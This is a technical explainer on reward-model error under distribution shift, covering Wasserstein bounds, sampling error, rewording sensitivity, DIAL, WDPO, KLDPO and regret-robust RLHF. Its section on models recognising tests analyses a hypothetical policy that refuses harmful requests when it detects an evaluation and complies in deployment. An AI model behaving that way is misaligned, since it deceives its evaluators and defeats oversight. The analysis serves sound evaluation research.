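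Exact matching takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues give the running time of standard methods as proportional to N³ log N for samples of size N, so doubling N multiplies the running time by more than eight. Faster methods exist, but their guarantees depend on further assumptions about the distances.

Entropy-regularised transport reduces the cost. It looks for the coupling γ that minimises

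average distance moved + ε × KL(γ, independent coupling),

where the independent coupling sends the mass from every starting point to destinations in the proportions of T. The penalty favours plans that spread mass over many destinations. An algorithm called Sinkhorn finds the solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table, and each round takes time proportional to N². Since the penalty is never negative, the minimum is never below the exact transport cost for the same samples, provided that the algorithm has converged.

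The penalty also makes the cost of moving a distribution to itself greater than zero. A common correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each distribution's cost of moving to itself. In the running example, where W1 is 0.019, the results are:

| ε | S to T | S to itself | T to itself | Sinkhorn divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0194 | 0.0008 | 0.0098 | 0.0141 |
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0020 | 0.0377 | 0.0010 |

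With ε at 1, the transport cost from T to itself is higher than from S to T, so the cost needs correcting before it can measure difference. But the corrected cost is only about a twentieth of W1, and multiplying it by L would give a limit of 0.0008 for an error gap of 0.0152. Only the uncorrected cost is safe to use in the bound, and even this is an upper estimate only for the samples at hand.

The third method trains a neural network, known as a critic, to assign high numbers to contexts from S and low numbers to contexts from T. Its objective is

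average of g on S − average of g on T − λ × average of (slope of g − 1)²,

where g is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the gradient penalty. Training usually measures the slope at points between the vectors for a context from S and a context from T. DIAL uses a critic too, but for training rather than measurement.

If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the difference between its averages can't exceed W1. The method therefore gives a lower bound on W1, which may be far too low if training stops early or the network is too small. In the running example, a critic with a slope of 0.5 between the two kinds of context would give an estimate of 0.0095. With L at 0.8, the calculated bound on the performance gap would be 0.0076, half the true gap.

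A critic can also overestimate the distance. The penalty discourages slopes above 1 but doesn't forbid them, and a slope of 1.2 would give an estimate of 0.0228. A large network might also memorise the samples, but a developer can guard against this by calculating the averages on new contexts. Checking the slope is harder because it would have to be at most 1 everywhere, including at points where the penalty was never evaluated.

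### How many contexts are enough

Even with perfect matching, W1 estimated from samples can be much too large in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose S and T are identical, with contexts spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, so the true W1 is 0. If we draw 1,000 contexts from each, few of those from T will have a close neighbour among those from S, so the estimate will be well above 0.

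A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume 2.55r¹⁰, so balls around 1,000 sample points can't fill the unit cube until r is about 0.456, when their total volume reaches 1. The average distance from a new context to its nearest sample point is therefore at least 10/11 of this radius, or 0.41. The average matched distance can't be smaller, so the estimate is at least 0.41 on average even when the two distributions are identical. For comparison, two random points in this cube are only about 1.3 apart.

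The radius shrinks as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many contexts, or about a million from each distribution. In d dimensions, for d above 2, the sampling error usually shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). With a 384-dimensional embedding, halving the error would nominally require 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, times as much data.

Real texts occupy only part of the space of possible vectors. If they vary mainly along a few directions, or lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, that smaller number of dimensions determines how quickly the error in estimating W1 falls as data is added. With three such dimensions, halving the error takes about eight times the data. A developer can't get this benefit just by discarding coordinates, because that brings different contexts closer together, which reduces W1 but can raise L or make it infinite.

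Sliced Wasserstein distances also reduce the data needed. They project the vectors onto a random line, calculate W1 there by sorting the points, and average the results over many lines. Sorting is fast, and for well-behaved distributions the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions.

The disadvantage is that a sliced distance is smaller than W1, because projection never moves two points further apart. Two points at distance 1 in 384 dimensions are on average 0.04 apart after projection onto a random line. If every context shifts by the same vector, a developer could correct for this by multiplying by 25, but no single factor works for all pairs of distributions. Sliced distances are useful for detecting a shift or comparing several shifts, but they can't replace W1 in the basic bound.

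As with test sets, these samples may contain no examples of a rare kind of context. If the missing kind makes up 0.02% of deployment, its absence has little effect on W1, since moving 0.0002 of the probability a distance of 1 adds only 0.0002. The absence has a much greater effect on the estimate of L if the reward model's error on that kind is very different from its error on everything else.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating how much a sample misses. The total probability of the kinds of context absent from a sample is roughly the share of the sample made up of kinds that occur exactly once. If every exact wording counts as its own kind, this share is close to 1 because almost every prompt is unique. The rule is therefore informative only after a developer groups contexts into broader kinds.

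### Measured sensitivity to rewording

Researchers have mostly tested the reward model's contribution to L, by rewording inputs without changing which response is better.

Some research on images assumes smoothness instead. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) assume that an image's reward changes at a limited rate as its embedding changes. This lets them score an image at three stages of its production and estimate the scores in between. The assumption is reasonable for successive versions of one picture but less plausible for text, where adding "not" can reverse the meaning.

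*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the questions and answers in a standard benchmark. Some were trivial, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others paraphrased the text, introduced typos or changed how code was formatted. The paper tested ten reward models that were among the best available in December 2024. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appeared in one format and the incorrect answer in another. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

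Accuracy alone understates the sensitivity, since Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but left most rankings intact. The transformed texts weren't always exactly equivalent to the originals, because a typing error can change the meaning of a sentence.

Prompt paraphrases have a much smaller effect on average. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write three paraphrases of each prompt and left the responses unchanged. Differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1–5% of the variance in the scores of seven reward models, a typical change of 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the earlier conversation, which can alter what a good answer would be, changed the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations.

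These results are compatible. *reWordBench* changed responses as well as prompts in most cases, and included deliberately awkward formats. A reward model could be stable under ordinary paraphrases but very sensitive to a few unusual changes. *Poolwise* itself includes an example. Reward models normally score a response much lower when it is attached to the wrong prompt. Removing only the end-of-text marker reduced this penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a marker.

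Estimating L from raw scores can also overstate the part of it that matters for preferences. On one dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but for essentially none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Some of this variation may come from the per-prompt offsets that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. A developer interested in preferences should therefore measure how quickly score differences between responses to the same prompt change, rather than how quickly raw scores change. But the offsets are not always noise. On another dataset, where human ratings did vary between prompts, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made all six models worse at selecting good responses from a mixed pool.

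Training can reduce sensitivity to rewording. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each response in the training data and penalised the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the original benchmark and on the transformed version.

| Questions | Standard model, original | Standard model, transformed | Penalised model, original | Penalised model, transformed |
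|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalised model lost less accuracy under transformation in every category, including for changes very different from paraphrasing. But its accuracy was lower to begin with, and on safety questions it was still lower after transformation. Smoother scores may be a disadvantage on safety questions because similar wording can require opposite answers, but the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data may also explain the result.

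### Why observed ratios are too small

A developer could estimate L from any of these experiments by dividing each change in error by the distance between the two texts. Test sets such as *RMGAP* (2026), which has three equivalent wordings for each prompt, could supply suitable pairs. The largest ratio is a lower bound on L, because L is the largest ratio over all possible pairs and the test includes only some of them.

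A robotics benchmark shows how quickly the largest observed change can grow with the number of wordings. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models rate robots' progress towards a goal from 1 to 5 in 2,390 recordings. They reworded each goal about nine times, keeping the recording the same. One model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

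When the rewording replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict between failure and success for 4.1% of wordings, but 15.3% of recordings received both verdicts, depending on the wording. A single paraphrase per recording would have missed many of these contradictions, and nine will have missed others. Across all types of rewording, the share of recordings with contradictory verdicts reached 61% for the worst general model, compared with 3–11% for two smaller models trained specifically to score robots. These results come from video, so the percentages don't carry over to text reward models.

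There is also no obvious wording that developers could standardise on. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analyses six features of the instructions given to language models acting as judges, including how the instructions describe the judge's role and present the criteria. None of the six features consistently increased agreement between models.

Random sampling can greatly underestimate L. If a sample in the running example contains no rare contexts, the largest observed ratio is 0, whereas the true L is 0.8. Searching for steep changes gives a better lower bound, but the true L may still be higher.

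For some networks, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. These bounds are usually far too large to be useful. If each of 30 layers could at most double a distance, the bound would be 2³⁰, or about a billion.

### When a model recognises a test

Another problem for the value gap is that a policy may behave differently when something in the context suggests a test. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell test conversations from real ones at rates well above chance, and that some mention in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model's behaviour changes, but it makes an abrupt change possible.

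Suppose a policy classifies 90% of test contexts and 10% of deployment contexts as tests. If it refuses harmful requests when it classifies the context as a test and complies otherwise, it will comply with 10% of harmful requests in testing and 90% in deployment, a gap of 0.8. If W1 between the harmful requests in testing and deployment is 0.02, the Lipschitz constant of the compliance rate must be at least 40.

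More generally, the largest gap that such a rule can produce is the rate of correct recognition minus the rate of false alarms. A policy that recognised 60% of tests with a 40% false alarm rate could still produce a gap of 0.2. This limit does not depend on how far apart the texts are. The policy could recognise a test from an implausible company name or an unusually tidy set of files, which might barely change an embedding of the whole conversation.

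Adding the policy's classification to the distance would make the bound valid with a smaller L. If the distance between two contexts increases by 1 when the policy classifies one as a test and the other as real, at least 0.8 of the probability has to move between the two classes, so W1 is at least 0.8. If compliance depends only on the classification, L is 1. The resulting bound is valid, but it is at least 0.8, so it offers little reassurance. Tests that more closely resemble deployment, such as the replayed conversations in OpenAI's simulations, should reduce how often the policy recognizes a test.

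### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer embeds 1,000 contexts from S and 1,000 from T in a space where they vary in ten dimensions. Exact matching gives a distance of 0.52. Among the labelled contexts, the error changes most steeply between two that are 0.2 apart and have errors of 0.1 and 0.9, so L is at least 4. The product is therefore at least 4 × 0.52 = 2.08, which makes the bound vacuous.

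Most of the 0.52 may be sampling error. To check, the developer matches two separate samples of 1,000 from S and gets 0.50. Subtracting 0.50 from 0.52 isn't a valid way to estimate W1 in general, because in many dimensions a small shift is nearly at right angles to most of the gaps between matched points. A shift of length s then changes a gap of 0.50 to about √(0.50² + s²), so an s of 0.14 would be enough to produce 0.52. The real W1 could therefore be about 0.14 rather than 0.02, and with L at 4 the limit would be 0.56 rather than 0.08.

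More data would hardly help. Reducing the sampling error's contribution to 0.05 would mean cutting the sampling error to 0.0125, a fortieth of its present value. In ten dimensions, that would take about 10¹⁶ (40¹⁰) times as many contexts, and the estimate of L would still be only a lower estimate.

The calculation becomes informative if the developer can sort contexts into a few meaningful kinds and collect labels for each. In the running example, there are two kinds at distance 1. With 1,000 contexts from each distribution, the estimate of W1 would typically be about 0.019, with a standard error of 0.0045. If the developer also searched for 50 rare contexts and measured the reward model's error on them, the standard error of the difference in error between the kinds would be at most about 0.07. Adding two standard errors to each estimate gives a W1 of 0.028 and an L of 0.95, so the upper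 bound on the error gap is 0.027, compared with a true gap of 0.0152.

Grouping contexts, like using density ratios, assumes that the average error within each kind is the same in feedback and deployment. The developer can check this only by labelling some deployment contexts of each kind, including the rare kind.

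## Training against a shift in distribution

Developers can use the Wasserstein distance in training even if they can't estimate it well. They can train the reward model to represent feedback and deployment texts in the same way, which reduces the distance between the two sets of representations. Or they can assume that the deployment distribution lies within some distance of the feedback distribution and train for the worst distribution within that distance.

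### How DIAL reduces the distance

DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury's theorem was meant to justify, trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from the feedback domain and unlabelled responses from the deployment domain. The model is a language model without its last layer, so it turns each context and response into a vector of 2,048 numbers instead of predicting the next word. Two smaller networks take this vector as input. The reward head, a single linear layer, computes the score, and the critic estimates W1.

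Each round of training has three steps.

1. With the language model frozen, training adjusts the critic by the method described earlier, so that the difference between its average outputs on feedback and deployment texts estimates W1.
2. With the critic frozen, training adjusts the language model to make this difference smaller.
3. Training adjusts the language model and the reward head to fit the labelled comparisons, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

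The first two steps have opposing objectives. If the language model produces embeddings for which no critic can find a difference between the two distributions, the distributions match. The model could achieve this by giving every text the same embedding, but the third step discourages that because the reward head could not separate chosen from rejected responses with identical embeddings.

A smaller W1 between embeddings doesn't necessarily mean a tighter bound. Halving all of a model's embeddings and doubling the weights of its reward head would halve W1 but double the Lipschitz constant, leaving the bound unchanged. DIAL's objective includes W1 but not the Lipschitz constant.

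### Four transfer tests

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma-2b, a small language model from 2024. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the labelled source comparisons and one trained on labelled target comparisons. The last column shows how much of the gap between those two reward models DIAL closed. The figures are accuracies, except those for essays, which are correlations with human scores.

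| Test | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to three other languages | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | all |
| Formal to informal writing | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 58% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Argument fragments to whole essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

The language test used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. On legal advice in Korean, DIAL raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.69 for training on Korean labels. It improved on source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and in the ninth, source-only training already did as well as training on target labels. Even a model trained on labels in both languages averaged only 0.68.

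For the second test, a language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English to create the source data, and the original posts were the target. DIAL gained 2 to 5 points on each forum.

The third test involved no shift. The ten labelled examples were a random sample from the same safety dataset as the 130,000 unlabelled ones, so the true W1 was 0. DIAL helped because the unlabelled responses formed two groups, and matching the distributions moved each group towards the labelled examples of the same kind. The gain depended on which ten examples the researchers sampled. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.97 with one set, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 with another, where the standard error was 0.04.

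The essay test used fragments of 10 to 100 words as the source and student essays of roughly 200 to 600 words as the target. Two simpler methods did about as well as DIAL. One also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source responses, and the other trained it to predict target text. Both scored 0.567 to DIAL's 0.577, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The first method had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL, at 0.562 to 0.556.

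In the first three tests, the source and target came from a single dataset, so the same human choices applied to both. DIAL closed the least of the gap on the essays, which came from a separate dataset with its own scores. Essays also differ from fragments in length and in what makes them good, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered most. But a real product is more like the essay test in that its users made none of the choices in the feedback data.

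DIAL is also difficult to tune. It needed different settings in different tests to remain stable, and Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that training against a critic can be unstable. A developer with no labels from deployment would have trouble telling which settings had worked.

### Following the policy during reinforcement learning

DIAL can also adapt a reward model to response shift. Wu and Choudhury trained a policy with PPO on 227 prompts from XSTest, whose questions call for either help or a refusal. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled one response per prompt from the current policy and used these responses as the unlabelled target data. They then adapted the reward model and continued training the policy.

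The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Another language model classified each response as complying or refusing, so the measure of success did not depend on the reward model. The procedure assumes that people's preferences among the new responses follow the same pattern as among the old ones, but unlike the reweighting methods of Ackermann and colleagues, it doesn't need the old and new policies to produce overlapping responses.

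### Matching the wrong categories

DIAL can pair categories the wrong way round, as the earlier odd-one-out example shows. If a reward model learns the rule "not fruit" from lists of fruits with one vegetable, it fails on lists of vegetables with one fruit.

Suppose each comparison has one preferred and one rejected response, so half of the responses in each domain are fruits and half are vegetables. Embedding fruits with fruits and vegetables with vegetables gives a W1 of 0, even though every target answer is wrong. Embedding the odd items together also gives a W1 of 0, with every target answer right. The critic's estimate and the loss on the source comparisons are the same in both cases, so the objective does not favour the correct arrangement.

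DIAL did well on a more varied version of this task, in which each list had four items from one of five food categories and one item from any of the others. Across all 20 pairs of source and target categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.32 to 0.56, where guessing would give 0.20. A model trained only on fruit lists scored 0.09 on snack lists, probably because it had learned to avoid fruit even when fruit was the odd one out. DIAL raised this to 0.46. The variety in the target data probably helped, but 44% of answers were still wrong on average.

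Matching is also the wrong aim when the same kinds of context occur in different proportions. In the running example, overdose questions make up 0.1% of S and 2% of T. If a is the distance between the embeddings of overdose questions and everyday writing requests, W1 is 0.019a. Reducing it to 0 would require embedding most of the overdose questions from deployment like everyday writing requests, and the reward model then couldn't score them differently. More likely, 0.019a is too small to affect training much, and the model stays as bad on overdose questions as before.

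### The worst distribution within a radius

The alternative is to leave the distance as it is and prepare for it. In distributionally robust optimisation, a developer chooses a radius δ and minimises the worst average loss over the ambiguity set, which here contains every distribution T with W1(S, T) ≤ δ. For a suitable loss f with Lipschitz constant L,

worst average of f within δ = E_S f + Lδ.

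The basic bound shows that the worst average can't be higher than this. To show that it can be this high, take a case x from S and another case x′ at a distance d, where the loss is higher by almost L × d. Moving a probability of δ/d from x to x′ gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of exactly δ from S, and raises the average loss by almost (δ/d) × L × d = Lδ. This requires x to have a probability of at least δ/d under S, so d may have to be large.

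A loss is therefore suitable if it keeps rising at close to its steepest rate over long distances. The logistic loss −log σ(z) does this because its slope approaches −1 as the lead z becomes very negative, so the result that Chu and colleagues use holds for it. Suppose every comparison in the data has a lead of 2, for a loss of 0.127, and the radius δ is 0.1. In the worst distribution, a very small share of comparisons has extremely negative leads. For example, moving one comparison in a thousand to a lead of −98 uses up the whole radius and raises the average loss to 0.225, just short of the limit of 0.227.

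For a reward model with a linear head, the score is the product of a weight vector w and the embedding. If we measure the distance between two comparisons by how far the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings has moved, the Lipschitz constant of the loss is the length of w. The developer then minimises

average loss + δ × (length of w).

This is an ordinary penalty on large weights, which statisticians use to prevent overfitting. It makes the scores change less steeply in every direction, and uses no information about the direction in which deployment will shift. It also assumes that people's choice in a comparison stays the same however far the comparison's embedding moves, which is false for the two questions about locked phones.

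### What the radius changes

Adding Lδ affects training only because L differs between models. Suppose a developer must choose between three reward models in the running example.

| Reward model | Error, common kind | Error, rare kind | Average on S | Worst average, δ = 0.019 | Worst average, δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1008 | 0.1160 | 0.421 |
| B | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.1054 | 0.1129 | 0.263 |
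| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2001 | 0.2020 | 0.240 |

Ordinary training would choose A. The deployment distribution is at a distance of exactly 0.019 and is the worst one within that radius, so the fifth column also gives each model's error in deployment. A developer who set δ to 0.019 would choose B, which has the lowest deployment error of the three. A developer who set δ to 0.4 would choose C, whose deployment error is almost 80% higher than B's.

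B does better only on the rare kind of context, so the developer needs some rare contexts in the feedback data to discover its advantage. Without them, the developer would measure errors of 0.1 for A and 0.105 for B, would see no difference in error between kinds for either, and would judge A better at every radius.

### Wasserstein DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method, Wasserstein DPO or WDPO, looks for the policy that minimises

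the largest average DPO loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the feedback data.

Each data point consists of a context, two responses and a label for the winner, so the ambiguity set includes prompt shift, response shift and preference shift. Xu and colleagues are mainly interested in preference shift, such as differences between regions or groups of users.

Nobody can search this set directly, so they use an approximation based on W2, which averages squared distances. Suppose each comparison i moves by a small vector vᵢ. Its loss changes by about gᵢ · vᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient, the vector that gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. W2 limits the average squared length of the moves to δ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average loss can then rise by at most

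δ × √(average of |gᵢ|²),

and it rises by this much if every comparison moves along its own gradient. WDPO adds this quantity to the ordinary DPO loss. W1 would have led to the steepest slope anywhere, but this penalty uses a typical slope at the training examples.

The approximation leaves out much of what the exact objective covers.

- **Labels.** Text comes in whole words, which have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues calculate the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent words in the model's first layer. The label has no gradient either. The penalty therefore covers slight changes to the texts but never a change in which response wins, although preference shift is the paper's main concern.
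- **Distant contexts.** In the running example, the error is the same for all contexts of one kind, so the gradient is 0 at every training example and the penalty disappears. A W2 radius of 0.138, the square root of 0.019, would nevertheless include the deployment distribution, in which the average error is 0.0152 higher.
- **Large shifts.** The theorem behind the approximation, by Rui Gao and colleagues, applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. This is how sampling error behaves. The distance between feedback and deployment doesn't shrink when a developer collects more of the same feedback.

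Xu and colleagues also drop the square root and use the average of |gᵢ|² instead, which makes the method practical on many processors. They justify this by noting that √x is less than x when x is above 1, so the new penalty is at least as large as the old one. But when the average is below 1, the new penalty is smaller. For example, an average of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.04δ instead of 0.2δ.

### The proved rate

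Xu and colleagues also prove how quickly WDPO approaches the best robust policy as the data grow. The proof covers log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a known list of features and θ is the parameters to learn. It assumes that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

The error in θ is then at most proportional to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and four times as much for DPO. Both rates are upper bounds, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the difference.

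The constants in the bound are also large. Suppose θ has length at most 1, β is 0.1, the measure of coverage is 0.1, and the confidence level is 95%. Two such parameter vectors are at most 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 2, which takes about 27 million comparisons. The theorem also bounds the error relative to the best parameters for the chosen ambiguity set, so it does not guarantee good performance in a deployment outside that set.

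### Reweighting instead of moving

The same paper introduces KLDPO, which replaces the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence. The worst distribution within a KL radius has a simple form. It gives each comparison a weight proportional to

exp(loss / τ),

where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius. This is the same calculation that gave the best policy under a KL penalty, with losses in place of rewards. Training on the worst-share average is a blunter version, which gives full weight to the worst 2% of cases, for example, and none to the rest.

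In the running example, a τ of 0.265 raises the share of rare contexts from 0.1% to 2%, their share in deployment. KLDPO can therefore account for a change in proportions, which WDPO's gradient penalty can't. But if the feedback contains no rare contexts, no value of τ will add them.

Reweighting is risky because comparisons with a high loss may be ones that labellers got wrong or disagreed about, rather than ones from a neglected kind of context. Some of the experiments used very small values of τ. With τ at 0.005, a comparison with a loss 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few comparisons in each batch can determine nearly the whole update.

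Xu and colleagues relate their work to several other robust methods. In work from March 2025, Debmalya Mandal and colleagues use total variation to define the ambiguity set for both RLHF and DPO. This set lets a fixed share of the probability move anywhere, so it doesn't matter how the distance between texts is measured. They give guarantees on how well the training procedure minimises the robust loss, while Xu and colleagues give guarantees on the parameters learned from a finite sample. Junkang Wu and colleagues use robust optimisation to protect against noisy labels rather than a shift. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues divide the data into known groups and train for the group with the highest loss. This seems the most direct protection for a rare kind of context that developers can identify, because it needs no radius, though it still needs labelled examples from each group.

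### Results for WDPO and KLDPO

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it with preferences that shifted gradually towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences and got worse as the test preferences shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable. In the second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on preferences for two qualities at once, such as truthfulness and complexity, then scored it on five separate measures. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, including three that were not used in training.

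The third experiment trained Llama models of three sizes on preferences from a general reward model and tested them on a public set of six benchmarks. The table shows results for three of these benchmarks, with ranges covering two settings of δ or τ. The researchers did not run WDPO on the 8-billion-parameter model because it requires two gradient calculations per step.

| Benchmark | Model size | DPO | WDPO | KLDPO |
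|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1B | 0.48 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Following instructions | 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Following instructions | 8B | 0.62 | not run | 0.72–0.75 |
| Mathematics | 1B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.03 | not run | 0.22–0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning | 1B | 0.35 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.32–0.33 |
| Multistep reasoning | 3B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
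| Multistep reasoning | 8B | 0.44 | not run | 0.34–0.36 |

KLDPO produced the largest gains, but with the largest model it also lost 8 to 10 points on multistep reasoning. The gains from WDPO, the Wasserstein version, are mostly a few hundredths, and Xu and colleagues report no error bars.

The table omits the models' scores before preference training, so a higher score with KLDPO might mean that it improved the model or only that it did less damage than DPO. The mathematics results suggest damage, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 after DPO, lower than the 0.08 scored by a model an eighth of its size.

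### Uncertainty about the reward

Robust methods can also treat the reward function as uncertain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) addresses a familiar problem in RLHF, where the learned score keeps rising as training continues but the true quality of the responses peaks and then falls.

Their ambiguity set contains distributions over reward functions. For a given prompt, a reward function is a list of rewards, one for each possible response, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences. Since a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, the Wasserstein condition reduces to requiring that, for each prompt, the absolute differences between the true average rewards and the learned scores sum to at most δ.

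The paper uses the same prompt distribution for training and deployment, so the method does not protect against prompt shift, even though it uses a Wasserstein distance. The method addresses errors in the learned reward, including those that arise because users and labellers want different things.

The obvious robust approach is to maximise a policy's worst-case value. Wang and colleagues argue for minimising its worst-case regret instead, which is the difference between the best value any policy could achieve under some plausible reward and the value this policy achieves under the same reward. To calculate it, compare the policy π with one that always gives response i. An adversary with a budget of δ does the most harm by raising the reward of response i, which widens the difference by δ(1 − πᵢ). If rᵢ is the learned score of response i, then

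worst-case regret = δ + (largest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ) − (average learned score under π).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5.

| Method | Probabilities of the three responses | Average learned score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest learned score | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
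| Least worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Maximising the worst-case value splits the probability evenly between the best two responses, even though the reward model ranks one above the other. Minimising regret also splits the probability, but gives more to the higher-ranked response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly and only the sizes of the rewards are wrong, the policy that minimises regret has a true value at least as high as the policy that maximises the worst-case value.

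They also compare the two approaches using density ratios. The guarantee for worst-case value depends on how much more likely a response is under the best policy than in the feedback data. The guarantee for regret depends on the difference between the probabilities two policies give a response, divided by its probability in the data. If both policies give a response a probability of 40% and the data give it 1%, the first ratio is 40 and the second is 0.

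### Regret results

These probabilities can't be calculated directly because a language model has too many possible responses. The practical version modifies GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. The modification adds a bonus that is largest for responses with a high learned score and a low probability under the current policy. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate there.

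Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, against one reward model and measured quality with a larger one that was not used to update the policy. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's highest gain in quality over the initial policy during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gain in quality | Gain in learned score at that point |
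|---|---|---|
| Regret, main version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The main version beat GRPO by 0.16. At each method's peak, the learned score overstated the gain by 1.10 for the main version and 1.53 for GRPO. The simpler version, which uses a fixed rule to give the whole bonus to one sampled response, did slightly worse than PPO with no robust correction. Much of the advantage therefore depends on implementation details.

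Two features of the experiment favour the method. Wang and colleagues set its starting budget from the measured disagreement between the two reward models, and tuned other settings on prompts scored by the larger model. To do the same, a developer would need human judgements or a better reward model than the one used in training. The experiment also compares the methods at their peaks, which nobody can identify from the learned score alone.

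### Choosing the radius

None of these methods derives the radius δ from theory. To cover a particular deployment, δ must be at least as large as the distance between the feedback data and the deployment data, and estimates of that distance for text can be several times too high. In the example with three reward models, setting δ to 0.4 instead of 0.019 led to the wrong choice.

In their language-model experiments with WDPO, Xu and colleagues multiplied a penalty on gradients with respect to word vectors by 0.005 or 0.01, so these values don't measure what share of users could ask a new kind of question before the protection failed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the value changed the instruction-following score by 0.03, about as much as the difference between WDPO and DPO.

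Labelled data from deployment would let a developer compare several radii and keep the best, and it would also be useful for training. In Wu and Choudhury's essay test, training on target labels raised the correlation from 0.516 to 0.857. That took thousands of labelled essays, however. A few hundred labels might be enough to choose a radius but too few to train a reward model from scratch.

### The cost and the shifts tested

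Training against a shift can greatly reduce performance when no shift occurs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the prompts did not shift, maximising worst-case value gave a peak gain of 0.79, about a third less than PPO's 1.20. Their regret method shows that this loss can be avoided when the reward is uncertain. Wu and Choudhury report DIAL's accuracy only on the target domains, so its effect elsewhere is unknown. For example, a reward model that improved on Korean could have become worse at English.

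The shifts in these experiments are also easier to create than to find in a real product. Wu and Choudhury translated or rewrote existing comparisons. In their first two experiments, Xu and colleagues used the same kinds of prompt throughout and changed the weights on a model's scores, using a change from fear to anger to represent a change from one group of people to another. Their benchmark tests used new kinds of prompt but measured skills such as mathematics rather than user preferences.

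None of the three studies tested a kind of context that was rare in the feedback and more common in deployment. Under such a shift, WDPO's penalty would depend on the slope of the loss at other kinds of examples, and KLDPO would depend on the few rare examples it had. A kind of context that makes up 0.1% of the feedback would be absent from 88% of batches of 128 comparisons, the batch size Xu and colleagues used for the Llama models.
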